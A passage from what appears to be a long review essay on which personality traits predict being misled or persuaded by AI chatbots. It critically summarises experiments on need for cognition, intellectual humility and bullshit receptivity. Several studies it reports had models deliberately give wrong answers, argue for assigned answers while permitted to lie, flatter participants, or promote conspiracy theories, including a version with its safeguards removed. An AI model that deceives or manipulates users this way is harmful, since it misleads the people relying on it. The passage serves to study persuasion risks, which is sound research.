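Whenever q is above about 0.36, this exceeds the 45.8% that people managed alone. Real chatbots get such problems right far more often than that, and GPT-4o had to be told to give wrong answers. People who prefer to think for themselves may therefore avoid some errors but pass up more correct answers. That may be a reasonable way to keep one's skills, but it doesn't show better judgement about what to believe.

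The pooled comparison in the table's last row looks more favourable. It includes only problems on which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. In 73.2% of those cases they gave the chatbot's answer, in 19.7% they rejected it and answered correctly, and in 7.1% they rejected it but still answered incorrectly. Shaw and Nave call the second outcome "cognitive offloading", which is an odd name because these people rejected the chatbot's answer and solved the problem themselves. With an odds ratio of 0.46, a person who would otherwise surrender in 80% of such cases would do so in about 65%.

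The pooled estimate of 0.46 is consistent with the uncertain result from the first experiment, because it lies inside that result's confidence interval and draws on much more data. Unlike the first analysis, though, the pooled one counts a rejection as a success only if the person then found the right answer. People who enjoy puzzles are probably better at them, so part of the 0.46 may reflect skill at reflection problems rather than alertness to bad advice.

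The second experiment, with 485 people, again found no reliable link between need for cognition and whether people followed the chatbot's advice once they had consulted it (p = 0.16). That analysis combined good and bad advice. If people who enjoy thinking follow good advice more and bad advice less, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts, the two effects would tend to cancel out.

The second experiment's evidence that chatbot users score lower on need for cognition is much weaker than it looks. Shaw and Nave found that the 315 people who had used the chatbot at least twice scored lower than the 170 who had used it once or never, 3.36 against 3.57, with a p-value below one in a billion. A t-test comparing two groups totalling 485 people can have at most 483 degrees of freedom, which reflect the number of independent observations. The article reports 2,404.6 for this test, and 2,269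 and 2,484.5 for the same comparison on trust and intelligence.

The most likely explanation is that the test counted each person seven times, once per problem, which would produce about 2,400 degrees of freedom. Counting each person once makes the standard error about 2.6 (√7) times larger, which reduces the t-value from 6.2 to 2.3 and raises the p-value to about 0.02. The difference in trust remains highly significant after this correction, with a t-value of about 5.7. Another analysis in the same experiment related need for cognition directly to chatbot use and gave a p-value of 0.10. The pooled odds ratios don't have this problem because they come from models that account for several answers from the same person.

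The experiments also varied people's motivation and ability to think, the two requirements for scrutiny in the elaboration likelihood model. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each problem whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20.0% among people without payment or feedback. In the pooled data, this treatment multiplied the odds of surrender by 0.38, a slightly larger reduction than the one associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in need for cognition. A 30-second limit per problem multiplied the odds by 3.19. Both estimates are imprecise.

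### Reasoning questions and an adviser that may be lying

Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave wrong answers without trying hard to defend them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used one that argued for its answers. Participants first answered 30 questions, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. One question asked whether a bath filled to the brim, with a block of ice floating in it, will overflow when the ice melts (it won't). People got about half the questions right, no better than guessing.

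Each person then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the correct answer, an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer, and a "mixed" one argued for each twice. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. People in the feedback conditions saw the correct answer after each conversation, so they could learn how reliable the adviser was. The others had to judge from the conversations alone.

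The table shows how many people switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: feedback, participant unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: no feedback, participant unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: feedback, participant confident and correct | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: no feedback, participant confident and correct | 38% | not tested | 48% |

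With feedback, people learned to rely less on a bad adviser. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The gap between 48% and 38% could be chance. Most people evidently couldn't tell from the arguments that the adviser was unreliable, so people who enjoy thinking had plenty of room to do better.

People who enjoy thinking resisted slightly better. At the end of the first three experiments, participants completed a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion, whose ten subscales included need for cognition. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser disagreed with the participant. For each additional standard deviation of need for cognition, the adviser's success rate was 3.9 percentage points lower, and the shift in people's confidence was 3.6 points smaller. Someone one standard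 deviation above average would therefore be about 8 percentage points less likely to switch than someone one standard deviation below. By comparison, feedback on an unhelpful adviser's record lowered its success rate by 27 points in the third experiment.

The 3.9-point result has a p-value of 0.005 on its own. But testing ten subscales with no real effect gives up to a 40% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05, if the tests are independent. After a correction for this, the p-value was 0.054 for switching and 0.009 for the change in confidence. No other subscale passed the corrected threshold on either measure. The difference between 0.054 and 0.05 is unimportant, and the two outcomes are closely related, so the evidence is best described as moderate. It also comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers hadn't preregistered.

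A bigger limitation is that the analysis combined true and false claims. When the adviser argued for the truth, the participant had started out wrong, so resisting meant staying wrong. If the trait lowers persuasion equally for true and false claims, it reflects general stubbornness rather than discernment. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that the trait's effect depends on the quality of the argument, but the published analysis doesn't report testing this.

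Participants who rated their own expertise in physics, logic and probability higher were more often right at the start, but they were no harder to persuade (p = 0.40). In probability, they were if anything slightly easier to persuade. Jones and colleagues suggest that a willingness to think about the arguments may help more than expertise does. However, only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the study provides little evidence about real experts. A physics course also wouldn't cover a question like how smooth a scaled-down Earth would be compared with a billiard ball.

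People's confidence in their answer mattered more. When they were about 50% confident, the AI was almost equally persuasive whether it argued for the true or the false answer. At 90% confidence, arguments for the true answer succeeded about 17 percentage points more often than arguments for the false one, mainly because confident people who were correct were harder to talk out of their answer. This fits the theory's requirement of ability as well as motivation, since people who enjoy thinking still need some relevant knowledge.

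True answers had an advantage only in conversations. In the third experiment, some people received just a one-line hint stating the assigned answer, and true hints worked no better than false ones. Hints also changed only 17% of answers in the final round, compared with 42% for conversations. People were therefore responding to something in the conversation beyond the stated answer, which could have been the AI's arguments or its manner.

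The adviser's manner probably had some effect. The odds of persuasion were about 2.5 times as high when the adviser's first message complimented the participant's reasoning, after adjusting for what the participant had said first. The researchers didn't assign compliments at random, so they may not have caused the difference.

The fourth experiment compared human advisers with GPT-5 but did not include the trait questionnaire. Across all conversations, the AI persuaded people 83% of the time and the humans 65%. In the last conversation, the AI was far more persuasive with a good track record (90%) than with a mixed one (55%), while track record made little difference for humans.

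### Four weekly conversations about social issues

Reflection problems and questions about melting ice have right answers and few political consequences. In the Talk2AI project, 770 Italian adults talked to a chatbot about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. Each person kept the same topic and model for four weekly sessions of ten exchanges. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek-V3 and a Mistral model.

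The chatbots had no instructions to persuade users of any position. They received a hidden instruction in the user's first message to point out any fallacies in the user's arguments, and later hidden instructions to be concise and stay on topic. The website also encouraged users to push back, for example by asking the chatbot whether it was sure.

After each session, participants rated how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. People with higher need for cognition reported more change, as did people who trusted AI more or were more agreeable or extraverted. Carrillo and colleagues call these people psychologically susceptible and claim in their title that AI can persuade only them. Two kinds of statistical model showed the same overall pattern, with trust in AI as the strongest predictor.

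The data can't support so strong a title. Everyone in the study talked to an AI, so there is no comparison group to show what people would have reported after four weeks of talking to a friend or reading a leaflet. In the regression, the link with need for cognition is a b2, which relates a trait to an answer, not a b3, which would show that the trait changes the AI's effect.

Another problem is that the question asked people to estimate how much a conversation had changed them, and nobody compared their views before and after it. Carrillo and colleagues advise reading the answers as a sense of having been influenced, since ratings of conviction stayed fairly stable over the four weeks. They single out age and openness as predictors of conviction. If people who enjoy thinking had actually abandoned their opinions more often, need for cognition should also have predicted lower conviction.

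Stable differences between people accounted for much of the variation in reported change. One model explained 17% of the variation using the measured traits, the topic, the content of the conversations and similar features. Allowing each person their own typical level of reported change raised this to 55%. Some people may be much more persuadable than others in ways the questionnaires didn't measure, or some may just habitually move sliders further to the right.

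The sample also probably contains few people who strongly dislike thinking, because anyone who found long discussions with a chatbot tedious could drop out after any of the first three sessions. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 finished all four sessions, and the researchers kept 770 of them.

### Why the results conflict

The three studies differ in too many ways at once for any single comparison to settle the matter.

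| | Reflection problems | Reasoning questions | Social issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,372 | 671 | 770 |
| Chatbot's instructions | Give a right or wrong answer | Persuade, lying if useful | Point out fallacies |
| Outcome | Correct answers | Switching, and change in confidence | Self-reported change of opinion |
| When researchers measured the trait | After the task | After the task | Before each conversation |
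| People high in need for cognition | Less affected | Less affected | Reported more change |

Whether a chatbot was told to persuade can't explain why the studies' results conflict. Only Jones and colleagues told theirs to persuade, yet their result agrees with that of Shaw and Nave, whose chatbot just answered questions.

The difference in outcomes is the most convincing explanation. People who think hard about a conversation may say it gave them something to think about but keep their opinion, while people who pay less attention may gradually change theirs without noticing. The first experiment by Jones and colleagues shows that people's judgements can differ widely from their behaviour. After seeing the unhelpful adviser fail four times, 61% of participants still adopted its next answer, yet participants afterwards rated its reliability at an average of only 2.5 out of 7. People's ratings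 of how much their own opinions changed could be just as misleading.

Argument quality may also have affected the results. The models in the Italian study were allowed to state whatever they assessed as true, and good evidence was available on climate change and health. An automatic classifier found fallacies in 14.5% of their messages, but also in 17% of the users' messages. If most of the chatbots' points were sound, the theory predicts that people who enjoy thinking should be more persuaded by them. This would match the finding from the previous section that actively open-minded people changed their minds more when an AI argued against conspiracy theories.

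But if argument quality were the whole explanation, the trait should have had little effect on the reasoning questions. These mixed true and false arguments, so resistance to the false ones should have offset openness to the true ones, as in the worked example. The two may not have cancelled out because many of the true answers sound wrong, and careful readers may have found even some correct arguments weak. For example, the AI had less success convincing people that 0.999… equals 1 than that it doesn't.

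The topics could also matter because people can check the answer to a reflection problem just by thinking, but on climate change or health even people who enjoy thinking have to work with whatever evidence the chatbot provides. This remains a guess, since none of the studies varied the type of topic while holding the outcome constant.

The first two studies may have exaggerated the protective effect by giving the questionnaires after the tasks. Someone who has just relied on a chatbot for seven puzzles, or learned that an adviser fooled them four times, may be more likely to agree that thinking is no fun. The low score would then result from the person's behaviour rather than explain it. Jones and colleagues found some evidence against this. The full susceptibility questionnaire had a similar relation to persuasion in their experiment with feedback and in the one without, where participants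 never learned that they had been wrong. But the individual estimates are too imprecise to rule out the problem, and the timing wouldn't explain why the Italian study found a link in the opposite direction.

The wording of the scales could explain the results in both directions. Some people tend to agree with any statement they are shown. In the questionnaire that Jones and colleagues used, every need for cognition statement describes a dislike of thinking, so habitual agreers get low scores. If they also tend to agree with advisers, low need for cognition will correlate with being persuaded. In the Italian version, four of the six statements describe enjoyment of thinking, so habitual agreers score high on those four. If they also give high ratings when asked how much a conversation changed them, high need for cognition will correlate with reported change.

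In the Italian data, Carrillo and colleagues found that the scale's six statements fell into two groups, which they named "seek" and "diligence". The first contains all four positive statements and the second contains both negative ones. The groups may be two sides of the trait, or they may just reflect how people respond to positive and negative wording. The data are public, so other researchers can check whether people who reject the negative statements also report more change. If only agreement with the positive statements goes with reported change, the Italian result probably reflects response style.

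Testing the theory's prediction would take a larger study. Researchers would measure the trait some weeks in advance, randomly assign people to hear a sound or an unsound argument from the AI, and check whether the trait's effect differs between the two. If the difference were 3.9 points per standard deviation, the size of the effect Jones and colleagues found, a trial with one conversation per person would need roughly 5,200 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. The study should also use a current model, because the chatbots in these comparisons date from 2024 and early 2025. If newer ones make arguments with fewer flaws, people who enjoy looking for flaws will have less of an advantage.

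## Intellectual humility: whether readiness to revise a belief protects people

People who enjoy thinking can use their skill to defend what they already believe rather than revise it. Intellectual humility is recognizing that one's beliefs may be wrong and may need revising. People who score high on it are slightly less likely to believe false claims. But someone ready to revise a belief might also revise a correct one. The papers on the main experiments in which AI argues for or against conspiracy theories do not report whether humility made a difference.

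### Two questionnaires

The psychologist Mark Leary and colleagues published the General Intellectual Humility Scale in 2017. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) lists the scale's six statements, including "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong" and "I reconsider my opinions when presented with new evidence". All six describe how people treat their own opinions and other people's.

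Elizabeth Krumrei-Mancuso and Steven Rouse's Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale, from 2016, also covers feelings and manners. It has 22 statements in four groups. Hanel, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate*, give an example of each:

| Subscale | Sample statement | Agreeing with it |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to revising one's viewpoint | "I am willing to change my opinions on the basis of compelling reason" | Raises the score |
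| Respect for others' viewpoints | "I am willing to hear others out, even if I disagree with them" | Raises the score |
| Lack of intellectual overconfidence | "My ideas are usually better than other people's ideas" | Lowers the score |
| Independence of intellect and ego | "I feel small when others disagree with me…" | Lowers the score |

The four subscales are only loosely connected, with correlations ranging from 0.17 to 0.39 among the roughly 300 people Hanel and colleagues tested. Evidently, many people say they would change their minds for a good reason but also think their ideas are usually better than other people's.

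### Humility, low confidence, agreeableness and deference

A humble person can hold a belief with confidence, as long as they would give it up if the evidence contradicted it. Hanel and colleagues contrast humility with arrogance and servility. In their account, humble speakers have an opinion and want to convey it, but they also listen to other views. Servile speakers have no opinion, or think theirs isn't worth contributing, and tend to accept what others say.

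Servile people are probably easy for a chatbot to mislead, so a questionnaire that didn't distinguish servility from humility would make it unclear who is at risk. Leary's scale could have this flaw, because somebody who defers to everyone could honestly agree with all six statements. A third questionnaire, the Limitations-Owning Intellectual Humility Scale, is meant to avoid the problem by treating humility as a midpoint between servility and arrogance.

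Intellectual humility does not seem to be just agreeableness or low self-esteem. Scores on Leary's scale correlated at 0.21 with agreeableness among the 400 Americans Mahjabin and Baten tested. Hanel and colleagues found that the four Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse subscales correlated between −0.12 and 0.23 with agreeableness, and between −0.17 and 0.13 with self-esteem. But neither study compared humility with deference, which matters more for persuasion.

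### What people report and what they do

People's ratings of their own humility can be wrong, because arrogant people may sincerely believe they are open to other views. Mahjabin and Baten reply that the better questionnaires ask about habits instead, and cite evidence that wanting to look good has little influence on the answers. These questionnaires still depend on people noticing their own habits.

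Hanel and colleagues compared questionnaire scores with behaviour. They recorded 303 people, mostly young adults, debating English university tuition fees in small groups for 15 minutes. Each group included a researcher's accomplice, who resisted agreement. Linguists then scored each participant's humility from signs such as interrupting, yielding the floor, hedging and expressing certainty.

The linguists' scores had almost no correlation with any of the four subscales (−0.07 to 0.05). A sample of this size would very probably have revealed a true correlation of 0.2. The lack of correlation may be partly because the linguists' scores mostly reflect how someone happened to behave in one debate. Those scores weren't significantly related to agreeableness, extraversion or any other trait in the study either. Whatever the reason, a questionnaire score is a poor predictor of how humbly a person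 will argue.

Mahjabin and Baten point out that any single behaviour is an ambiguous sign of intellectual humility. People may stay polite in a disagreement because they are humble or because they dislike conflict, and they may look for more information out of humility, curiosity or anxiety.

The questionnaires do better at predicting who will check a claim. *Intellectual Humility Predicts Scrutiny of COVID-19 Misinformation*, by Koetke, Schumann and Porter, reports three studies that tested this with 1,232 people. PsyPost's *People with greater intellectual humility show greater scrutiny toward fake news* (2021) describes a study in which people saw two fake headlines that played down the importance of masks and could open a new tab to search. Those with higher humility scores were more likely to do so, even after the researchers controlled for analytic thinking, education and familiarity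 with the article. Searching like this could help protect people against sources invented by a chatbot.

### Humility and belief in misinformation

*Intellectual humility and misinformation receptivity* (Bowes and Fazio, 2024) combined 469 correlations from 27 papers with 33,814 participants. In this table, negative correlations for beliefs and positive correlations for intentions and behaviour mean that intellectually humbler people were less receptive to misinformation.

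| Outcome | Correlation with humility |
|---|---|
| **Belief in misinformation** | **−0.15** |
| Pseudoscience | −0.20 |
| Fake news | −0.12 |
| Conspiracy theories | −0.11 |
| **Intentions** | **0.13** |
| To investigate misinformation | 0.29 |
| To get vaccinated | 0.11 |
| Not to share fake news | 0.06 |
| **Behaviour** | **0.30** |
| COVID-19 precautions | 0.34 |

A correlation of −0.15 means that humility accounts for about 2% of the variation in people's belief in misinformation. Results also varied a lot between studies. Bowes and Fazio estimate that 90% of new studies of this kind would have true correlations between −0.41 and 0.11, so in some of them humbler people would believe slightly more misinformation.

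Humility appears to be more closely related to behaviour than to belief, but 47 of the 60 correlations for behaviour concerned COVID-19 precautions such as distancing and hand washing. The estimate was only 0.14 for looking up information against one's own view and 0.05 for general health behaviour, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Bowes and Fazio included only studies in which people rated their own humility, so their results can't show whether observed humility would predict false beliefs any better.

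Openness to revising one's viewpoint was more weakly correlated with belief in misinformation than two other parts of intellectual humility were. Lack of overconfidence had the strongest correlations (−0.21 to −0.28), followed by independence of intellect and ego (−0.17 to −0.19). Respect for others' viewpoints had almost none (−0.04 to −0.08). People who don't overrate their own ideas may therefore be better protected against misinformation than people who say they are willing to change them.

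The questionnaire's wording could also explain the correlation, as it could for need for cognition. The sample statements for the two subscales with the strongest correlations describe a lack of humility, so people who tend to agree with any statement would score low on them and also endorse more false claims, which would exaggerate the correlation. The same people would score high on the openness subscale, which would make any real correlation there look weaker.

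These correlations also describe what people already believed, and most of the studies didn't account for how committed people were to those beliefs. Gollwitzer, Bao and Oettingen (2024), in *Intellectual humility as a tool to combat false beliefs*, came closer to measuring susceptibility. In their first study, 495 Americans who hadn't rejected the idea that childhood vaccines can be unsafe completed three humility questionnaires and rated their beliefs about vaccines. They could then open as many as five links to accurate information, or none, before rating their beliefs again. A second study did the same with 389 people who believed that the 2020 US election had been rigged.

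Humble people opened more links, and people who opened more links moved further away from the false belief. But humility did not predict how much people's beliefs changed. The first study had about a 95% chance of detecting an effect of 1.7 points on a 100-point scale for each point of humility, so any direct effect is probably small. Gollwitzer and colleagues think one way humility works is by leading people to read more, which then changes their beliefs. This is uncertain because people chose how many links to open, and those who already doubted the false belief may have opened more.

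If intellectual humility works mainly by making people look at opposing views, it will matter less once a chatbot presents those views to everyone. It could still affect which conversations people start and whether they check what they hear.

### Why humility might backfire

All the information that Gollwitzer and colleagues offered was true. The case for expecting humble people to be easier to mislead has three premises:

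1. Humble people give more weight than others to evidence against their beliefs.
2. During a conversation they can check very little, so they judge evidence mostly by how convincing it seems.
3. A chatbot can make a false claim seem about as convincing as a true one.

If all three are true, a chatbot will move humble people further than others, toward the truth if it is honest and toward falsehood if it is not. In the regression from the first section, b3 for humility would be positive in both cases.

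The evidence on the first premise is mixed. Hanel and colleagues cite a study in which pairs who discussed a divisive topic changed their attitudes more if both partners were high in humility. However, humility did not directly predict belief change in the studies of vaccines and the election. Against the second premise, *The Development and Validation of the Epistemic Vice Scale* describes a study by Leary and colleagues in which humble people responded more to whether an argument was strong or weak. This would protect them from false arguments only when those arguments are poorly made.

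A defender of humility could reply that truly humble people also doubt their ability to judge who is honest. Suppose a listener gives a claim a 50% chance of being true and then hears a strong case for it. If the arguer is honest and can make a strong case for 90% of true claims but only 10% of false ones, the strong case is nine times as likely when the claim is true, so the listener should become 90% confident. If the arguer is a hired advocate who can make a strong case for 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones, the strong case is no evidence, and the listener should stay at 50%.

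If the listener has no idea which of the two is speaking, the probability of hearing a strong case is 0.9 for a true claim. For a false claim it is:

½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.5

The odds that the claim is true therefore rise from 1 to 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, which is a probability of 64%.

So three listeners who are equally ready to revise their beliefs can reasonably end up at 50%, 64% or 90%, depending on what they think of the speaker. Leary's scale doesn't capture this difference, because its statements refer to "new evidence" and "conflicting evidence" but not to how people decide whose evidence to accept.

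### Conspiracy experiments in both directions

Experiments published by Costello and colleagues in 2024 show that an AI can weaken belief in conspiracy theories with largely accurate arguments. GPT-4 Turbo responded to each participant's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory, over three rounds that took about eight minutes. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the comparison group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. Two months later, the effect in the first experiment had not measurably faded. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the AI as true.

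The effect was smaller among people more committed to the theory, but belief still fell by 5.8 points among those who rated it extremely important to their view of the world. The effect also varied with how strongly people believed the theory at the start, though not linearly. A general tendency to believe conspiracy theories made no significant difference. The article does not list humility or open-mindedness among its moderators.

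An AI arguing for conspiracy theories can be just as persuasive, as the section on dysrationalia described. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, January 2026) reports three such experiments, in which 2,724 people discussed a theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. The first experiment used a version of the model with its safeguards removed, but the standard version argued for the theories just as readily. It raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against.

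The results support the third premise. In the first experiment, people rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and more informative than the arguments against them. Their trust in AI also rose more after it argued for a conspiracy theory than after it argued against one. One reason may be that the AI was supporting something they already half believed. Persuasion didn't require outright falsehoods. Belief in the theories still rose by 13.4 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims.

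Truth had some advantage in the first experiment. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of people who heard the case against a conspiracy theory, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for one. A listener who requires very good evidence before changing their mind completely might therefore be safer than you would expect from the averages. When the researchers told the AI to use only accurate arguments, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but stayed about as good at refuting them.

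None of this shows whether humble people moved further, because the 2026 article reports no analysis of humility or open-mindedness either. It does report that in all three experiments, people prone to conspiracy beliefs responded less to the case against a theory, relative to the case for one. Political ideology mattered only in the first experiment, and trust in AI had no consistent effect. The experiments couldn't test the effect of strong commitment to a belief, because they included only people whose initial belief was between 25 and 75 out of 100.

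The closest evidence, also from the section on dysrationalia, is that people high in actively open-minded thinking changed their minds more when GPT-4 argued against conspiracy theories. The three premises predict this, but they also predict that such people change their minds more when an AI argues for a false theory.

Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory later had a corrective conversation, partly because researchers have a duty to debrief people they have misled. The researchers first told them that the AI might have given them false information. A second AI, which had the transcript of the first conversation, then rebutted the false claims one by one. This lowered belief by 17.7 points in the first experiment and 14.6 points in the second, leaving people in both experiments less convinced of the theory than they had been at the start.

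This is encouraging, but the correction came within minutes and the article reports no later measurement. The study also had no comparison group that received no correction, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the second conversation and how much from learning that the first AI had been misleading. Outside an experiment, people usually aren't told that a chatbot has misled them. The participants were willing to revise their beliefs twice in one sitting, and they ended up closer to the truth because their conversation with the honest AI came second.

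### Who resisted

People who feel that an AI has persuaded them seem to credit its arguments. Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* describes a separate study in which participants who felt persuaded overwhelmingly mentioned the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach. Similarly, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, by Boissin, Costello and colleagues, reports an experiment with 955 people in which the AI was about equally persuasive whether the researchers presented it as an AI or as a human expert.

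People who resisted the chatbot in the 2024 experiments often attacked the chatbot itself. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) analyzed the transcripts and report in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that resistance was prominent among the participants most invested in a theory. Some of these participants thought the chatbot was naive. One wrote, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Others distrusted its government sources or thought that liberals had programmed it. Some just noted that they hadn't changed their minds, while others were angry, including one who wrote, "I can't argue with a computer." Wardle and colleagues warn that the conversation may have strengthened such participants' beliefs.

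In terms of the worked example, these participants treated the chatbot as a hired advocate. The researchers had in fact told it to persuade them, but nearly all of its claims were true. The same suspicion would have protected them from a chatbot arguing for a false theory. An experiment that uses only a truthful chatbot therefore can't distinguish people who are closed to evidence from people who are careful about sources. To tell them apart, researchers would have to compare how the same kind of person responds to honest and dishonest chatbots.

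### Training humility through dialogue

Researchers have also used a chatbot to try to make people humbler. Mahjabin and Baten randomly assigned 400 Americans to one of two conversations with GPT-4.1. In the roughly 12-minute training conversation, the model explained intellectual humility, asked people to apply it to examples, and then asked them to invent their own. It asked one open question at a time. The comparison group spent the same time talking about healthcare, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

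After the training, scores on Leary's scale (7 points) rose by 0.26 points in the trained group and 0.07 in the comparison group, a difference of 0.19. Two weeks later the difference was still 0.19, both among the 346 people who completed all three questionnaires and in the full sample. Scores rose by more than measurement error would easily explain for 14.5% of the trained group and 4.5% of the comparison group.

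Mahjabin and Baten call this a moderate effect, with a standardised size of 0.46. They appear to have divided the gain by the spread of people's changes in score, which is small because humility scores are very stable. Compared with the spread of the humility scores themselves (0.76 points), the gain is only about 0.25 standard deviations, equivalent to answering one step higher on about one of the six statements.

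Even if the correlation between humility and false belief were entirely causal, a gain of this size would lower belief in misinformation by only about 0.04 standard deviations (0.25 × 0.15). The true gain in humility may also be smaller than the scores suggest. The model taught people to recognize the limits of their knowledge, be open to opposing views and be willing to revise their beliefs, and the questionnaire then measured much the same things, so some people may have learned which answers sounded humble. The effect lasted two weeks, which makes a passing wish to please the researchers a less likely explanation, but people could still have remembered the lesson.

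The experiment did not test whether the training changed how people respond to persuasion. This is a serious gap because the training encouraged openness to opposing views and willingness to revise beliefs, which could help a misleading chatbot as much as an honest one. The model's instructions specified revising beliefs based on "strong evidence" but did not include practice at recognising a dishonest source. Researchers could test whether the training helps or harms people by following it with a second chatbot that argues for a true claim with half of the participants and a false claim with the rest.

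## Bullshit receptivity: finding meaning in empty statements

Bullshit receptivity is the tendency to find profound meaning in impressive-sounding but empty statements. Psychologists measure it by showing people sentences that a computer has assembled at random and asking how profound each one is. Unlike questionnaires on need for cognition and intellectual humility, this test does not depend on people describing themselves accurately. People who give high ratings tend to believe more fake news and more paranormal claims. But no published study appears to have given the test to people who then talked to a chatbot or judged its writing, so the evidence on whether it predicts whom AI will mislead is indirect.

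### Frankfurt's definition

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made "bullshit" a technical term in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, using it to mean speech produced with indifference to the truth. A car dealer who says the brakes are fine when he knows they are faulty is lying, but one who says so without having looked, because it helps the sale, is bullshitting, even if the brakes turn out to be fine.

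Frankfurt thought bullshit was a greater threat to truth than lying because it undermines the value of truth, as *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) explains. Bullshit may also be more convincing than lies. *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people were more likely to believe false information from someone who ignored the truth than from a liar.

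### A test made of random sentences

Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) turned the concept into a test in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*. They took ten statements from two websites that randomly combine buzzwords into grammatical sentences. One of the sites uses words from the tweets of the author Deepak Chopra. Correct grammar makes a sentence look like an attempt to communicate. "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" might seem deep, but the same words in a jumbled order are obvious nonsense.

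People rate each statement from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound), and their average rating is their receptivity score. In the third of four studies, 114 people also rated genuine maxims and mundane statements:

| Type of statement | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" | 2.72 |
| Genuine maxim | "A wet person does not fear the rain" | 3.05 |
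| Mundane | "Newborn babies require constant attention" | 1.44 |

The empty statements in that study included ten real tweets by Chopra, which the researchers picked for their vagueness. People's ratings of the tweets and of the random sentences correlated at 0.89.

The first study tested 279 Canadian students, and the other three tested 187, 114 and 232 American online workers. Where the table gives two figures, they come from different studies.

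| Measure | Correlation with receptivity |
|---|---|
| Verbal intelligence | −0.37, −0.30 |
| Fluid intelligence | −0.27 |
| Cognitive reflection | −0.33 |
| Need for cognition | −0.13 (could be chance) |
| Faith in intuition | 0.30 |
| Paranormal belief | 0.35, 0.30 |
| Religious belief | 0.27, 0.27 |
| Belief in alternative medicine | 0.24 |
| Belief in conspiracy theories | 0.17 |

*People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit* (Dolan, 2025) describes a meta-analysis of 46 experiments with more than 13,600 people, which supports the direction of most of these links. Of the cognitive skills it covered, cognitive reflection had the strongest link with receptivity.

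Receptivity is related to intelligence but largely distinct from it. The correlations in the first study imply that verbal intelligence and cognitive reflection together account for only about 18% of the variation in receptivity. In the second study, holding verbal intelligence constant would lower the correlation between receptivity and paranormal belief only from 0.35 to about 0.30.

### Seeing depth everywhere or missing the difference

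People can get a high score because they see depth in almost everything, or because they can't tell empty statements from meaningful ones. Suppose three people give these average ratings:

| | Empty statements | Maxims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Carla | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

Anna has a much higher receptivity score than Ben, but they are equally good at telling empty statements from maxims. Carla has the same receptivity score as Ben but can't tell the two kinds of statement apart at all. In the terms of signal detection theory, Anna differs from Ben in response bias, and Carla differs from him in discernment. To measure discernment separately, Pennycook and colleagues subtracted each person's rating of the empty statements from their rating of the maxims and called the result bullshit sensitivity.

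Their fourth study shows how much this changes the results:

| Measure | Correlation with rating of empty statements | Correlation with rating of maxims | Correlation with sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding common reasoning errors | −0.21 | −0.14 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Paranormal belief | 0.30 | 0.11 | −0.21 |
| Belief in conspiracy theories | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.03 (could be chance) |
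| Belief in alternative medicine | 0.24 | 0.19 | −0.08 (could be chance) |

People who believed conspiracy theories rated both empty statements and genuine maxims higher than other people did, and by the same amount, so they were no worse at telling the two apart. Only people who believed in the paranormal were clearly worse at this. Sensitivity is the difference between the two ratings, and difference scores are often unreliable. But the published figures imply a reliability of about 0.75 for sensitivity, so measurement error can't be the main reason it wasn't linked to conspiracy belief.

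The evidence that good reasoners are better at telling the statements apart is mixed. Sensitivity correlated at 0.23 with avoiding reasoning errors in the third study but only at 0.10 in the fourth. The fourth study's correlation rose to 0.19 when the researchers left out people who knew who Chopra was and so might have recognised his style.

Some people see depth even in plain facts. In the third study, 22 of the 114 participants gave unusually high ratings to mundane statements. These participants also rated the empty statements higher than the others did, and they did worse on the reasoning problems.

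### Whether readers are wrong to find meaning

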